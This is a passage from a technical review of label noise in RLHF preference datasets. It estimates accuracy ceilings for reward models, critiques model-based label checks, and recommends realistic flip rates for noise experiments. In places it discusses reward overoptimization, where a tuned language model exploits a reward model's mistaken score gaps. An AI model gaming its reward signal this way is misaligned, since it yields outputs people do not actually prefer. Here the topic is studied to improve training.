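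*DualEval* reports the widest gap between two reward models on the same arena votes. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary reward model matched 74.2 percent of the votes and a public one matched 59.6 percent. On coding, they matched 73.9 and 57.3 percent. The gap of nearly 15 points on general prompts is far larger than sampling error, since the standard error of the 74.2 percent is 2.3 points. Unless the proprietary model was trained on these votes, the public model missed a lot of learnable signal.

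Public contests provide similar but less precise evidence. The WSDM Cup, run by a conference on web search and data mining, offered $50,000 in prizes for models that predict multilingual arena votes, with entries due in February 2025. According to clist.by, a site that tracks contests, the entry in 361st place had an accuracy of 68 percent, so hundreds of entries did at least that well. At the time, the open reward models in the table above scored 64 percent or less on PPE. The contest used different votes, so this comparison is only rough.

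### Why curated benchmarks allow higher scores

A reward model can score 95 percent on RewardBench because almost every pair has a clearly better response. Frick and colleagues describe the benchmark as a mix of existing comparisons with hand-checked labels, code with and without a bug, requests that a model should refuse, and adversarial examples. The reward models cause most of the remaining errors, although a few labels may still be wrong.

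On RewardBench 2, a model chooses among several responses, so guessing succeeds less than half the time. Lower scores there do not mean that the labels are noisier, and the 8B Skywork model's 78.2 percent is a better result than 78.2 percent on pairs would be. Neither that score nor the RewardBench score can be subtracted from an accuracy on arena votes to measure label noise.

High scores on curated pairs are also weak evidence of how well a reward model predicts ordinary preferences. In the table above, OffsetBias beats GPT-4o by more than 2 points on RewardBench but trails it by more than 8 on the arena votes. Liu and colleagues found that gains on RewardBench beyond 80 percent do not reliably carry over to other benchmarks. Frick and colleagues found that, among the strongest reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with how much people liked the language models tuned with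 them.

For noisy data, some teams set a maximum score and suspect any model that exceeds it. Zhu and colleagues do this for *TASTE*, their graphic-design dataset. They assume that a perfect model would match the majority of five designers on every unanimous or four-to-one vote and guess on every three-to-two vote, which gives 76.7 percent. They treat any accuracy above 78 percent as a probable sign that test data leaked into training. But even if 65 percent of designers prefer one image, a panel of five will often split three to two, and a good model can still predict which side is likelier to win. The range derived earlier from the same votes reaches 81 percent, so a score of 79 or 80 would justify a check but would not by itself show a leak.

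### The labels' limit or missing signal

A reward model's accuracy on new labels is also evidence about the ceiling, because no model can exceed the ceiling except by sampling luck. If a model matches a share *m* of the labels, two people from the pool must agree at least

$$A \ge \frac{1 + (2m-1)^2}{2}$$

of the time. This is the earlier upper limit on the ceiling, solved for the agreement rate. It gives a minimum for arena votes, which have no published agreement rate. The 74.2 percent in *DualEval* implies that two voters would agree on at least 62 percent of general pairs with a winner, or 58 percent if the true accuracy is two standard errors lower. The minimum assumes that the second voter comes from the same pool as the first, but a person who judges someone else's conversation may apply different standards from the person who started it.

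Suppose arena voters agree on about 65 percent of such pairs, as people do on most general-purpose data. The accuracy ceiling would then be between 73 and 74 percent if difficulty varies smoothly across pairs, and 77 percent if every pair is equally hard. The proprietary model in *DualEval* could gain at most a few points. A model at 64 percent could gain 9 to 13 points, and one at 70 percent could gain 3 to 7.

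The explanation depends on the score. Plateaus in the low 60s on arena votes came from the models, since better models have passed them on the same votes. At around 70 percent, accuracy still rises with model size, which suggests that models are missing some signal, and Liu and colleagues' strongest model does better than the 8B model in the table. In the mid-70s, there is a serious possibility that models have reached the limit set by the labels, but nobody can confirm this without an agreement rate. A second vote on 1,000 of the PPE pairs would measure that rate to within about 1.5 points.

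The gap is clearer in graphic design, where the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on *TASTE* scored at least 9 points below the ceiling derived earlier from the five designers' votes.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two pairs, which can distinguish the two explanations better than any overall score. The ceiling is close to 100 percent on pairs where all five people agree, so label noise cannot explain why a reward model scores only 80 percent on them. Such a model is failing to predict preferences that people share.

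## What noise rates do model-based checks of the labels give?

When a preference pair has only one label, as many do, some researchers estimate noise with a model instead of a second annotator. They train the model on the labels and count those that contradict its predictions as probable mistakes. These estimates range from 1 to 48 percent. Much of this variation comes from the checks themselves, because the model's mistakes also produce contradictions.

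### Ten reward models trained on Anthropic's labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cited Anthropic's 63 percent agreement and InstructGPT's 72.6 percent as signs of wrong labels in preference data, and then tried to find them. They worked on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data in four steps:

1. They set aside a tenth of the roughly 170,000 comparisons for validation.
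2. They trained ten reward models on the rest, with the same labels in a different random order each time.
3. For every pair, they subtracted each model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one, and averaged the ten differences.
4. They read a negative average as a sign of a wrong label, and an average near zero as a sign of an ambiguous pair.

In one pair, a crowdworker preferred a refusal to a reply that gave out a singer's home address, and the average difference was 9.16. In another, both replies responded to a request for a running routine by briefly asking what the person wanted, and the average difference was 0.0027.

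On about 25 percent of the training pairs, the ten models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had learned from these labels.

As an outside check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which they sorted by average score difference and split into groups of 500. GPT-4 chose the same response as the crowdworker 95.6 percent of the time in the group with the highest averages and 16.4 percent of the time in the group with the lowest. It therefore also rejected most of the labels with the lowest averages, but those 500 pairs are only about 3 percent of the validation set. Near an average of zero, GPT-4 agreed with 54.4 percent of the labels, which gives little reason to think that a label just below zero is wrong. The 25 percent figure includes all the labels just below zero.

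### What reversing the labels showed

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by average score difference, split them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two tenths scored about 50 percent, and those trained on the remaining tenths did much better. Accuracy improved when the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, which they took as confirmation that the labels were wrong.

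The same pattern would appear if no annotator had made a mistake. Suppose 75 percent of the pool sincerely prefers one response on every pair and 25 percent prefers the other. A good reward model learns the majority's choice and contradicts the other 25 percent of labels. A new model trained only on those labels learns to pick the less popular response, so it does worse than guessing on new pairs. If it is trained on the reversed labels instead, it learns the majority's choice and its accuracy rises. The experiment shows that the flagged labels go against a pattern that predicts most other labels, but not whether the people who gave them were careless or sincerely held the minority preference.

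Another result in the same paper is evidence against the view that reversing labels mostly removed errors. When Wang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, the model trained on the original labels predicted the crowdworkers' validation labels better than the models trained on reversed or softened ones. They attribute this to overfitting to noise, but a model cannot predict random errors on pairs it has never seen, and memorizing random errors in the training set should lower its accuracy on new labels. The original labels must have contained some regularity in the crowdworkers' choices that the corrections weakened. That regularity may be a bias that no developer wants, such as a liking for confident answers, or an ordinary preference that the ten models had learned poorly.

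### A dataset relabeled by one model

A year later, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version of the check in *RLTHF* to prepare data for a method that needs fewer human labels. They trained one reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and reversed every label that it contradicted. This changed 25 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20 percent of those in OpenAI's Reddit summaries.

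Reversing every contradicted label gives each pair the label that the reward model would have chosen. Xu and colleagues use these labels as the ground truth in all their experiments, including for the baseline they call "Human". Their best reward models reached 91.8 percent accuracy on Anthropic's data and 89.6 percent on the summaries. If two people agree on about 66 percent of Anthropic's pairs, no model could match more than 78 percent of the original labels. The 91.8 percent accuracy is possible because a model's labels are far easier to predict than people's choices.

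Reversal can still reduce noise if the reward model picks the pool preference more often than a single annotator does. If the model picks it on a share *t* of pairs, the share of labels that contradict the pool changes from the flip rate *e* to 1 − *t*. With a flip rate of 25 percent, that share falls to 10 percent if *t* is 90 percent, but rises to 30 percent if *t* is 70 percent.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect by tuning a small language model on each version of the labels and comparing its answers with those of the starting model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers to 4,000 test prompts per dataset. On Anthropic's data, the win rate was 51.0 percent with the original labels and 55.7 percent with the reversed ones. On the summaries, it was 59.4 and 60.2 percent. The standard error of each win rate is about 0.8 points, so the gain on Anthropic's data is real, but the gain on the summaries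 may be chance. They conclude that reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled. The result on Anthropic's data shows that the new labels are closer to Claude's judgment, but not that they are closer to what the annotators preferred.

### Flags on single responses

The widest range of estimates comes from one table in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares each label with a classifier's predicted probabilities. Roughly, Cleanlab flags a label when the classifier gives another class a probability at least as high as it usually gives to real members of that class.

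Pan and colleagues study reward models that score one response at a time, and their labels describe single responses instead of pairs. For three of the datasets, they used a threshold to convert a numerical score into a high or low label. The score was helpfulness for HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall score for UltraFeedback, and severity of harm for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They don't say how they labeled single responses in Anthropic's data or in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. The Anthropic set has 321,600 samples, about twice its 161,000 training pairs, so each pair probably became two samples, one labeled "chosen" and one labeled "rejected".

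We calculated the last column of the table ourselves. It shows how many labels would change if every response were given the more common label.

| Dataset | Labels from | Share flagged | Share contradicted by always giving the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.44% | nearly 50% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% | about 10% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.09% | about 27% |
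| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | people | 38.97% | 50%, if both responses are included |
| SHP | people | 47.77% | 50%, if both responses are included |

The first three values in that column come from the paper's test results. Dividing a model's squared error by 1 − *R*² (the share of variance it fails to explain) gives the variance of the labels. For HelpSteer this is 0.063 / 0.692 = 0.091, which is the variance of a two-way label split about 10 to 90. HelpSteer's low flag rate is therefore weaker evidence of clean labels than it seems, since a classifier that ignored the text and always chose the more common label would contradict only about a tenth of the labels.

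The two high rates arise partly because the classifiers judge each response alone. "Chosen" means better than one particular alternative, which the classifier doesn't see. Suppose that every label were correct and that the two responses in each pair were independent draws from the same distribution of quality. A response better than 60 percent of the others would still lose 40 percent of its comparisons. Averaged over all responses, a classifier given each response's exact quality would contradict 25 percent of the labels. If half of the variation in quality came from the prompt, because some questions are harder to answer well, a classifier that judged overall quality would contradict 33 percent.

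Cleanlab also flags about half of all labels when the classifier has no skill, because the classifier's probabilities are then unrelated to the labels and about half of them exceed the usual value for the other class. The 47.77 percent flagged in SHP is close to that level, so it mostly shows that the classifier could hardly tell chosen comments from rejected ones. It is weak evidence that nearly half of the preferences are wrong.

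### The same datasets under another check

Pan and colleagues treat the three low rates as evidence that those datasets are clean enough to serve as ground truth. An earlier check gives a different picture of two of them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran an existing reward model, FsfairX, over several public preference datasets. It gave the chosen response the higher score on only 70 to 80 percent of pairs in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. That amounts to 20 to 30 percent contradicted labels, compared with 6.09 and 3.58 percent flagged by Cleanlab. (The HelpSteer data may come from a different release.)

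Part of the gap arises because some checks label single responses while others compare pairs. A classifier can label both responses in a pair "high" and still be unable to rank them. Djuhera and colleagues found that score differences in HelpSteer clustered around zero, which suggests that many of its pairs contain nearly equal responses. The checking model's training data matters too. FsfairX was trained on a mixture of preference datasets, so it can disagree with GPT-4's labels on UltraFeedback even where GPT-4 applied its standards consistently. A classifier trained only on UltraFeedback's labels would learn GPT-4's habits and contradict few of those labels.

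The share of labels that a model contradicts is 100 percent minus its measured accuracy. By the formula in the previous section, that share depends on both the labels' flip rate and the model's error rate, so a single rate cannot separate the two. If every label has the same flip rate and the model has never seen the labels, a rate of 25 percent could come from labels with no flips and a model that misses the pool preference on a quarter of pairs. It could also come from a perfect model and a flip rate of 25 percent, or from a flip rate of 15 percent and a model that is wrong on 14 percent of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues found fewer contradicted labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of programming answers, than in the other sets they checked. They suggest that missing features and syntax errors make the better answer easier to recognize. That would lower both the flip rate and the model's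 error rate, and the check can't show how much each fell.

### Anthropic's data: models compared with people

The table compares the model-based rates with the flip rates that human agreement implies. The range for Anthropic's data runs from the lowest value at 66 percent pairwise agreement to the highest value at 63 percent.

| Dataset | Check | Labels contradicted | Flip rate implied by human agreement |
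|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten reward models, Wang and colleagues | about 25% | 22–37% |
| Anthropic | One reward model, Xu and colleagues | 25% | 22–37% |
| Anthropic | Cleanlab on single responses, Pan and colleagues | 38.97% | 22–37% |
| Reddit summaries | One reward model, Xu and colleagues | 20% | 17–28% |

The reward-model figures fall inside the human ranges, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both groups checked labels they had trained their models on. The 25 percent is the share of training labels that the models failed to fit. Model mistakes raise this share relative to the flip rate, and memorizing labels lowers it. Wang and colleagues show that accuracy on the training set keeps rising after the first pass through the data, while accuracy on new pairs stalls or declines. Longer training would therefore have produced a lower noise estimate from the same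 labels.

Averaging ten models does little to fix either problem. It removes differences caused by the order of the training examples, but all ten were trained on the same labels, so they share most of their mistakes.

### An upper limit on the flip rate

A model-based check gives firmer information when the model has never seen the labels. Label noise limits how accurate any model can be on new labels, so the flip rate cannot exceed the share of those labels that a model contradicts, apart from sampling error. Based on the accuracy of Anthropic's own reward model on held-out labels, the flip rate is at most 26 percent in the first stage of data collection and 33 percent in the third. Both limits are below the 37 percent maximum implied by human agreement. A better model would lower them further, but only repeated human judgments can establish a minimum flip rate.

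This limit covers every kind of flip, including sincere minority preferences. It doesn't cover mistakes that most annotators share, because the model learns them and doesn't flag them. If most crowdworkers prefer a thorough but false answer to an honest admission of ignorance, the model will flag the labels of the few who checked the facts.

The flags are more useful for choosing which pairs to judge again. A team could show 300 flagged pairs and 300 unflagged ones to five new annotators each, without revealing the original label. If nearly all five reject the label, it was probably a mistake or reflected a rare taste. If they split three to two, the pair was a close call, and reversing its label would replace one defensible choice with another. Comparing the two sets would also show whether the model's flags find contested pairs better than a random draw.

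## Which noise settings in experiments are realistic?

Two annotators who copied a gold reward model's labels would agree on every pair, while human annotators agree on 60 to 75 percent. Some researchers who use artificial preferences therefore corrupt part of the labels so that their data resemble human data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) traces overoptimization partly to noisy and subjective annotations, so an experiment without noise could miss one of its causes. Other researchers add noise to compare training methods that are meant to tolerate bad labels.

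Researchers usually pick a round number for the noise rate, such as 10 or 25 percent. One can judge whether that rate is realistic by calculating how often two annotators with that much noise would agree and comparing the result with the agreement rates in real preference datasets.

### From a flip rate to an agreement rate

The formulas that turned agreement into a flip rate also work in reverse. If a share *e* of the labels contradicts the gold reward, two labels drawn independently for the same pair agree at a rate *A* within these limits:

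$$\frac{1 + (1-2e)^2}{2} \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - e$$

The lower limit applies when every label is equally likely to be flipped, and many experiments add noise this way. The upper limit applies when all the flips fall on pairs that would split people evenly. The table also includes the middle case used earlier, in which difficulty varies smoothly from pair to pair. All the agreement rates are calculated from the flip rates.

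| Flip rate | Agreement, same flip rate on every pair | Agreement, smooth spread of difficulty | Agreement, pairs unanimous or evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| 17.5% | 71% | 76% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 73% | 80% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 67% | 75% |
| 30% | 58% | 61% | 70% |
| 33.6% | 55% | 58% | 66% |
| 35% | 54.5% | 57% | 65% |

Uniform flip rates between about 15 and 28 percent produce agreement in the human range of 60 to 75 percent. If difficulty varies smoothly across comparisons, the matching flip rates are 18 to 31 percent.

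Reversing a share of labels introduces twice as many errors as replacing the same share with random ones, because a random label matches the original half the time. If a researcher replaces 25 percent of clean labels with coin tosses, only 12.5 percent end up reversed, and two labels independently produced this way agree 78 percent of the time. If a paper reports "25 percent noise" without saying which procedure it used, that could mean either 62.5 or 78 percent agreement.

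Noise also adds up when the labels were imperfect to begin with. Take 1,000 labels, of which 200 already contradict the pool preference, and reverse a random quarter of them. The reversal repairs 50 of the 200 wrong labels and spoils 200 of the 800 right ones, so 350 are now wrong. In general, flipping a share *f* of labels that already have a flip rate *e* gives a total of

$$e + f - 2ef$$

### The settings and the reasons for them

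Two papers from 2026 corrupt existing datasets to test new training methods. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their version estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. To test it, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses with a fixed probability in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4.

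In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on preferences graded on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. They corrupt 25 to 100 percent of the labels, either by moving a label one level, to imitate annotators who use the scale differently, or by replacing it with a random level, to imitate what they call catastrophic failures.

The table lists these settings beside those from studies discussed earlier. Except where noted, the agreement column assumes the labels were clean before the researchers corrupted them.

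| Study | Noise | Labels reversed | Agreement between two such labels | Inside 60–75%? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2022) | None | 0% | 100% | No | None needed |
| *ABC-Align* | Random error added to quality scores | About 2.5% | About 96% | No | To give a realistic amount of disagreement |
| Dubois and colleagues | Half of the labels replaced by coin tosses, on top of varied annotators | 25%, or about 35% in total | About 55% | No | Smallest rate tried that produced overoptimization |
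| Aouad and colleagues | Labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula | 33.6% | About 58% | Just below | Real preference data are noisy, and the formula is standard |
| Cho and colleagues | Uniform swaps | 5, 10, 20 and 30% | 90.5, 82, 68 and 58% | Only at 20% | Controlled test of robustness |
| *When Human Preferences Flip* | Reversal by a rule based on content | 10, 20, 30 and 40% | 100% | No | The chance of an error depends on what the annotator reads |
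| Afsharrad and colleagues | Random replacement of 25% or 50% of graded labels | About 11 and 21% | About 80 and 64% | Only at 50% | Imitates catastrophic failures |
| *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Anthropic's data | Uniform swaps on human labels | 30%, or 39–45% in total | About 52% | No | Cites human agreement of 76 and 73% |

Aouad and colleagues say their noiseless setting, in which the response with the higher gold reward always wins, is the one Gao and colleagues used. Noiseless labels make sense for studying overoptimization by itself, but the results then apply to a reward model trained on labels more consistent than any that people have supplied.

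*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* and *AlpacaFarm* both cite human agreement rates alongside their noise settings, but neither derives its flip rate from them. Dubois and colleagues chose the rate in *AlpacaFarm* for the behavior it produced, and several other papers test a range of rates. Testing a range is reasonable if it includes realistic rates, but two of the four rates that Cho and colleagues test correspond to annotators who agree more than 80 percent of the time. The noise rate affects which methods look good. Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with one trained by ordinary DPO on the uncorrupted labels. With 5 percent of labels swapped, two competing robust methods, γ-PO and Dr.DPO, won 52 and 51 percent of comparisons, so the noise seemed not to hurt them. With 20 percent swapped, they won 44 and 43 percent. These win rates come from one small set of prompts, so a gap of a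 few points between two methods could be chance.

Replacing labels with random levels on a seven-level scale does less harm than the corruption rate suggests, because a random level falls on the opposite side three times in seven and on "no preference" once in seven. Corrupting 25 percent of the labels therefore reverses about 11 percent of the winners and turns about 4 percent into ties. Afsharrad and colleagues find that performance at this setting matches the clean baseline. But two annotators with these error rates would agree on about 80 percent of the pairs where both picked a winner, which is more often than people usually do. Half of the labels would have to be random to match the agreement rate of crowdworkers, and at that level Afsharrad and colleagues claim only that "meaningful learning persists".

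The one-level shift is milder still, because it turns a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference but never reverses it. Even when the researchers shifted every label, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, against 0.843 without corruption. This is useful evidence about annotators who disagree on what "much better" means, but not about annotators who disagree on which response is better.

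### AlpacaFarm's labels were noisier than people's

*AlpacaFarm* uses a noise rate of 25 percent. Dubois and colleagues tried several rates and compared their simulated annotators with people. They wanted the simulator to reproduce the overoptimization seen with human labels, which labels from a single GPT-4 prompt had not done.

To find a noise rate that produced overoptimization, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on labels with 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent flipped. They tested each with best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger *n* means stronger optimization. Twenty-five percent was the smallest flip rate at which the win rate rose and then fell as *n* increased. (The accompanying text gives the 17.5 percent setting as "0.17%", an apparent misprint.) Overoptimization grew roughly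 in step with the flip rate.

Coin tosses replaced half of the labels, so only the other half required paid judgments from language models. Those judgments came from 13 simulated annotators, two of which had instructions to prefer long or short responses. The annotators already disagreed with each other, and the coin tosses added further noise.

The size of the excess follows from the paper's error rates, which compare each annotator with the majority vote of three others. The last two columns convert each error rate into a flip rate and a pairwise agreement rate, assuming that every pair is equally hard.

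| Annotators | Error against a majority of three | Flip rate | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 8% | 85% |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 26% | 20% | 68% |
| People | 35% | 27% | 61% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | 43% | 35% | 55% |

The unflipped annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often than people did, and the flipped ones much less often. The flipped annotators agreed 55 percent of the time, which is only 5 points above chance, while people were 11 points above chance. Dubois and colleagues nevertheless describe both simulated values as close to the human one.

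Matching people would have taken about 12 percent added flips, because 0.20 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.20 × 0.12 is 0.27. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If each pair were instead either unanimous or evenly split before the flips, the figure would rise only to about 15 percent. Flipping 12 percent of the labels is equivalent to replacing about a quarter of them with coin tosses, instead of half.

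If the ablation started from the same 13 annotators, its 17.5 percent setting had a total flip rate of about 30 percent. That is slightly higher than the 27 percent for human labels, yet the human labels produced overoptimization and this setting did not. In that case, the amount of noise cannot fully explain what happened with human labels. Human flips may fall on different pairs than simulated flips, or the crowdworkers may have shared tastes, such as a liking for lists, that the reward model learned and the tuned models then exploited. The extra flips in *AlpacaFarm* may stand in for such causes. They make the simulator reproduce the overoptimization curve, as intended, but they do not measure human noise.

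Another result in the paper fits this reading. Models were tuned with reinforcement learning on three kinds of labels, and people compared each model's answers with those of an OpenAI model. The model tuned on human labels won 55 percent of the time, and the one tuned on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50 percent. The one tuned on the noisy simulated labels won 43 percent, no better than the starting model's 44 percent. Human labels were therefore useful despite their noise. The comparison favors them somewhat, because the people judging the answers came from the same kind of pool as those who labeled the training data.

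Dubois and colleagues say the flips imitate one annotator's inconsistency. The three-day repeat test described earlier suggests a rate below 25 percent. Its repeat rates of 68 percent with ties and about 83 percent without them correspond to flip rates of 20 and 9 percent, though these figures are rough because only ten people took part.

Researchers who copy *AlpacaFarm*'s 25 percent flip rate into another experiment may get a different amount of noise. Flipping 25 percent of the labels from a noiseless gold reward gives 25 percent total noise and an agreement rate of 62.5 percent, which is realistic for crowdworkers. Flipping the same share of labels from several language models, or of human labels, gives far more noise than people produce.

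### Where the flips fall

If uniform flips reverse fewer than half of the labels, the more popular response in every pair stays more popular, so the noise does not change which response a perfect reward model should prefer. Dubois and colleagues rely on this when they call their noise unbiased.

Uniform flips are unrealistic because they mislabel close calls and obvious choices at the same rate. With a 25 percent flip rate, a quarter of the labels on every kind of pair favor the worse response, even when that response is nonsense. People disagree more on some pairs than on others. Of the two Reddit comparisons described earlier, each with 22 votes, one was unanimous and the other was evenly split. The Bradley–Terry formula reproduces this pattern, giving a contrary label 45 percent of the time for a pair with a score gap of 0.2 and 5 percent of the time for a pair with a gap of 3.

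When people split 55 to 45 on one pair of responses and 95 to 5 on another, a reward model can learn from the splits that the second pair has a much larger reward gap. Flipping 25% of clean labels uniformly at random erases this information, because every pair then splits 75 to 25 and the best-fitting gap is always 1.1.

Uniform flips also produce data that the Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit. Suppose that response *a* is better than *b* by a gap of 1.1, and *b* is better than *c* by the same gap. The gap between *a* and *c* must then be 2.2, so the formula predicts that *a* beats *c* in 90 percent of labels. With uniform flips, *a* beats *c* in only 75 percent. The noise therefore forces the reward model to compromise among the three pairs.

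Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing each label from the formula. Their flip rate of 33.6 percent was not set in advance but resulted from the gaps between the gold scores of the two responses in each pair. All of their responses came from one 4-billion-parameter model, so many pairs probably had close scores. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, two labels drawn this way would agree on about 58 percent of pairs, slightly below the lowest human estimates for general prompts, the 59 to 63 percent for MultiPref. Multiplying the gaps by about 1.4 to 1.7 before drawing the labels would raise agreement to the 63 to 66 percent typical of crowdworkers, and multiplying them by about 2.5 would raise it to 73 percent.

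Their main finding held with noisy labels: the best gold reward that optimization could reach still grew with the number of comparisons as their theory predicts, but the fit was looser. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 95 percent of the variation with noisy labels and 99 percent with clean ones. They suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern becomes clear. In the proof, noise averages out because each response is compared with many others, but in the experiment each response appeared in only one comparison, so the reward model had to average over similar responses. Human datasets often have the same limitation, so the experiment is a better guide to them than the proof.

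*When Human Preferences Flip* simulates pair-dependent noise differently. It calls a fixed flip rate unrealistic because the chance of a mistake should depend on the text an annotator has to read. The researchers compute a flip probability for each pair from features such as response length, how predictable the wording is to a language model, and the gap between the responses' scores. They reverse the label on every pair whose probability exceeds 0.8, and adjust the calculation until the reversed share reaches 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent.

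This procedure makes noise depend on the pair, but unlike human disagreement, it always flips the label once a pair passes the threshold. Two annotators who followed this rule would make the same mistakes and agree 100 percent of the time. The procedure therefore imitates a bias that all annotators share, and agreement rates cannot show how much of that bias is realistic.

The procedure does not target close pairs when it flips labels. The researchers start from random weights and control only the total share of flipped labels, so the rule could just as well reverse the labels on long, clear-cut pairs. They also removed the closest pairs, on which people disagree most, from UltraFeedback before adding noise, to start from cleaner data.

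On a version of Anthropic's data with 40 percent of labels reversed, the paper's own method picked the right response in 99 percent of test pairs, compared with 59 percent for ordinary DPO. The method did so well because the reversals followed a pattern it could learn. It estimates each label's flip probability from the length of the responses, so it can find many of the reversed labels when a rule based on features like length determined which labels to reverse. Random reversals would leave no such pattern, and a method would have to rely on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones.

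Cho and colleagues test a simpler kind of pair-dependent noise. They replace up to 30 percent of the pairs with ties, meaning pairs whose two responses have equal scores. At 30 percent, if all the remaining labels were clean, the flip rate would be 15 percent and the agreement rate 85 percent. With ties alone, 54 percent of the pairs would have to be ties to reach 73 percent agreement, and 74 percent to reach 63 percent agreement. Unlike swaps, ties represent pairs that have no better response, but real datasets also contain many pairs on which people lean moderately one way.

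For the Reddit summaries, the gain from having three labelers vote fell between what uniform noise predicts and what we would expect if difficulty varied smoothly across pairs. Uniform flips therefore approximate the amount of noise in that dataset tolerably well, though its published rates exclude ties. Pair-dependent noise is the safer assumption for data where labelers had to choose between similar responses.

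### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and concluded that reward model performance "remains unaffected by label flipping until 30-40% of labels are flipped". If that is so, the choice between 16 and 25 percent noise would hardly matter.

The paper's numbers are less reassuring than the summary. With 30 percent of labels flipped, reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, depending on the dataset and model size. The lowest value is for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data. If its peak was about 70 percent, which is typical for that data, its accuracy fell to about 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It would have lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. On the same assumption, a model that kept 93 percent of its peak would have lost about a quarter.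 Anthropic's labels already had substantial noise before the flips, so the total flip rate in this experiment was 39 to 45 percent.

Even where accuracy holds up, it measures only whether the better response gets the higher score, so the size of the gap between scores can change without affecting it. In the same experiments, the predicted probability that the chosen response wins moved toward 50 percent as the noise increased, and the reward models became less overconfident. On UltraFeedback, the average difference between predicted confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The paper attributes the stable accuracy to this loss of confidence, since an uncertain model can still rank two responses correctly.

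Optimization, however, depends on the scores themselves. When a developer picks the best of 1,000 responses, or trains a model to earn high scores, the outcome depends on the few highest-scoring responses. A reward model that ranks ordinary pairs well may still score one of those responses too high. Afsharrad and colleagues show that the size of mistakes can vary greatly at similar accuracy levels. On RewardBench, a standard reward model made 433 errors with an average score gap of 3.8, while their model made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. Part of that difference may reflect the scale on which each model scores, but a tuned language model would exploit large mistaken gaps.

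*When Human Preferences Flip* directly compares accuracy with the quality of the tuned model. The table gives its results for ordinary DPO on a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often another language model judges the tuned model's answers better than those it gave before preference training.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
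|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-based data: accuracy | 99% | 94% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Anthropic-based data: win rate | 87% | 34% | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| UltraFeedback: accuracy | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
| UltraFeedback: win rate | 67% | 60% | 56% | 65% | 64% |

On the Anthropic-based data, reversing 10 percent of labels lowered accuracy by 5 points and win rate by 53 points. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell steadily and was close to guessing with 40 percent of labels reversed, while the win rate was down 11 points with 20 percent reversed and then recovered to within 3 points of its starting value. Accuracy was a poor guide to quality in both cases. These results do not measure overoptimization under random noise, because DPO has no separate reward model and the reversals followed a rule, but they do show that accuracy alone cannot rule it out.

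The AlpacaFarm ablation remains the more relevant evidence, because it varied the flip rate and measured the quality of the selected responses. It found a change in behavior between 17.5 and 25 percent added flips, which is within the range where *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found little effect on accuracy. Researchers who study overoptimization therefore have good reason to choose the flip rate carefully.

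### Recommended settings

The table gives flip rates for labels that would otherwise match the gold reward exactly. Each row starts from an agreement rate between two individual annotators. The rates for a majority of three assume that the three annotators come from the same pool and vote independently.

| Labels to imitate | Agreement between two single annotators | Uniform flips | Pair-dependent flips |
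|---|---|---|---|
| One screened and coached annotator | 72–73% (OpenAI's summaries, InstructGPT) | 16–17% | 20–21% |
| One crowdworker, varied prompts | 63–66% (*AlpacaFarm*, HREF) | 22–25% | 26–28% |
| Majority of three screened annotators | 72–73% | 7–8% | 14–15% |
| Majority of three crowdworkers | 63–66% | 12–15% | 19–22% |

The pair-dependent column is the better default. It assumes labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score gaps rescaled until the share of labels that favor the lower-scored response matches the value in the table. At the same agreement rate, its flip rates are higher than the uniform ones because many flips fall on pairs where either label is defensible. Using a uniform rate of 28 percent to imitate crowdworkers would therefore overstate the damage from label noise.

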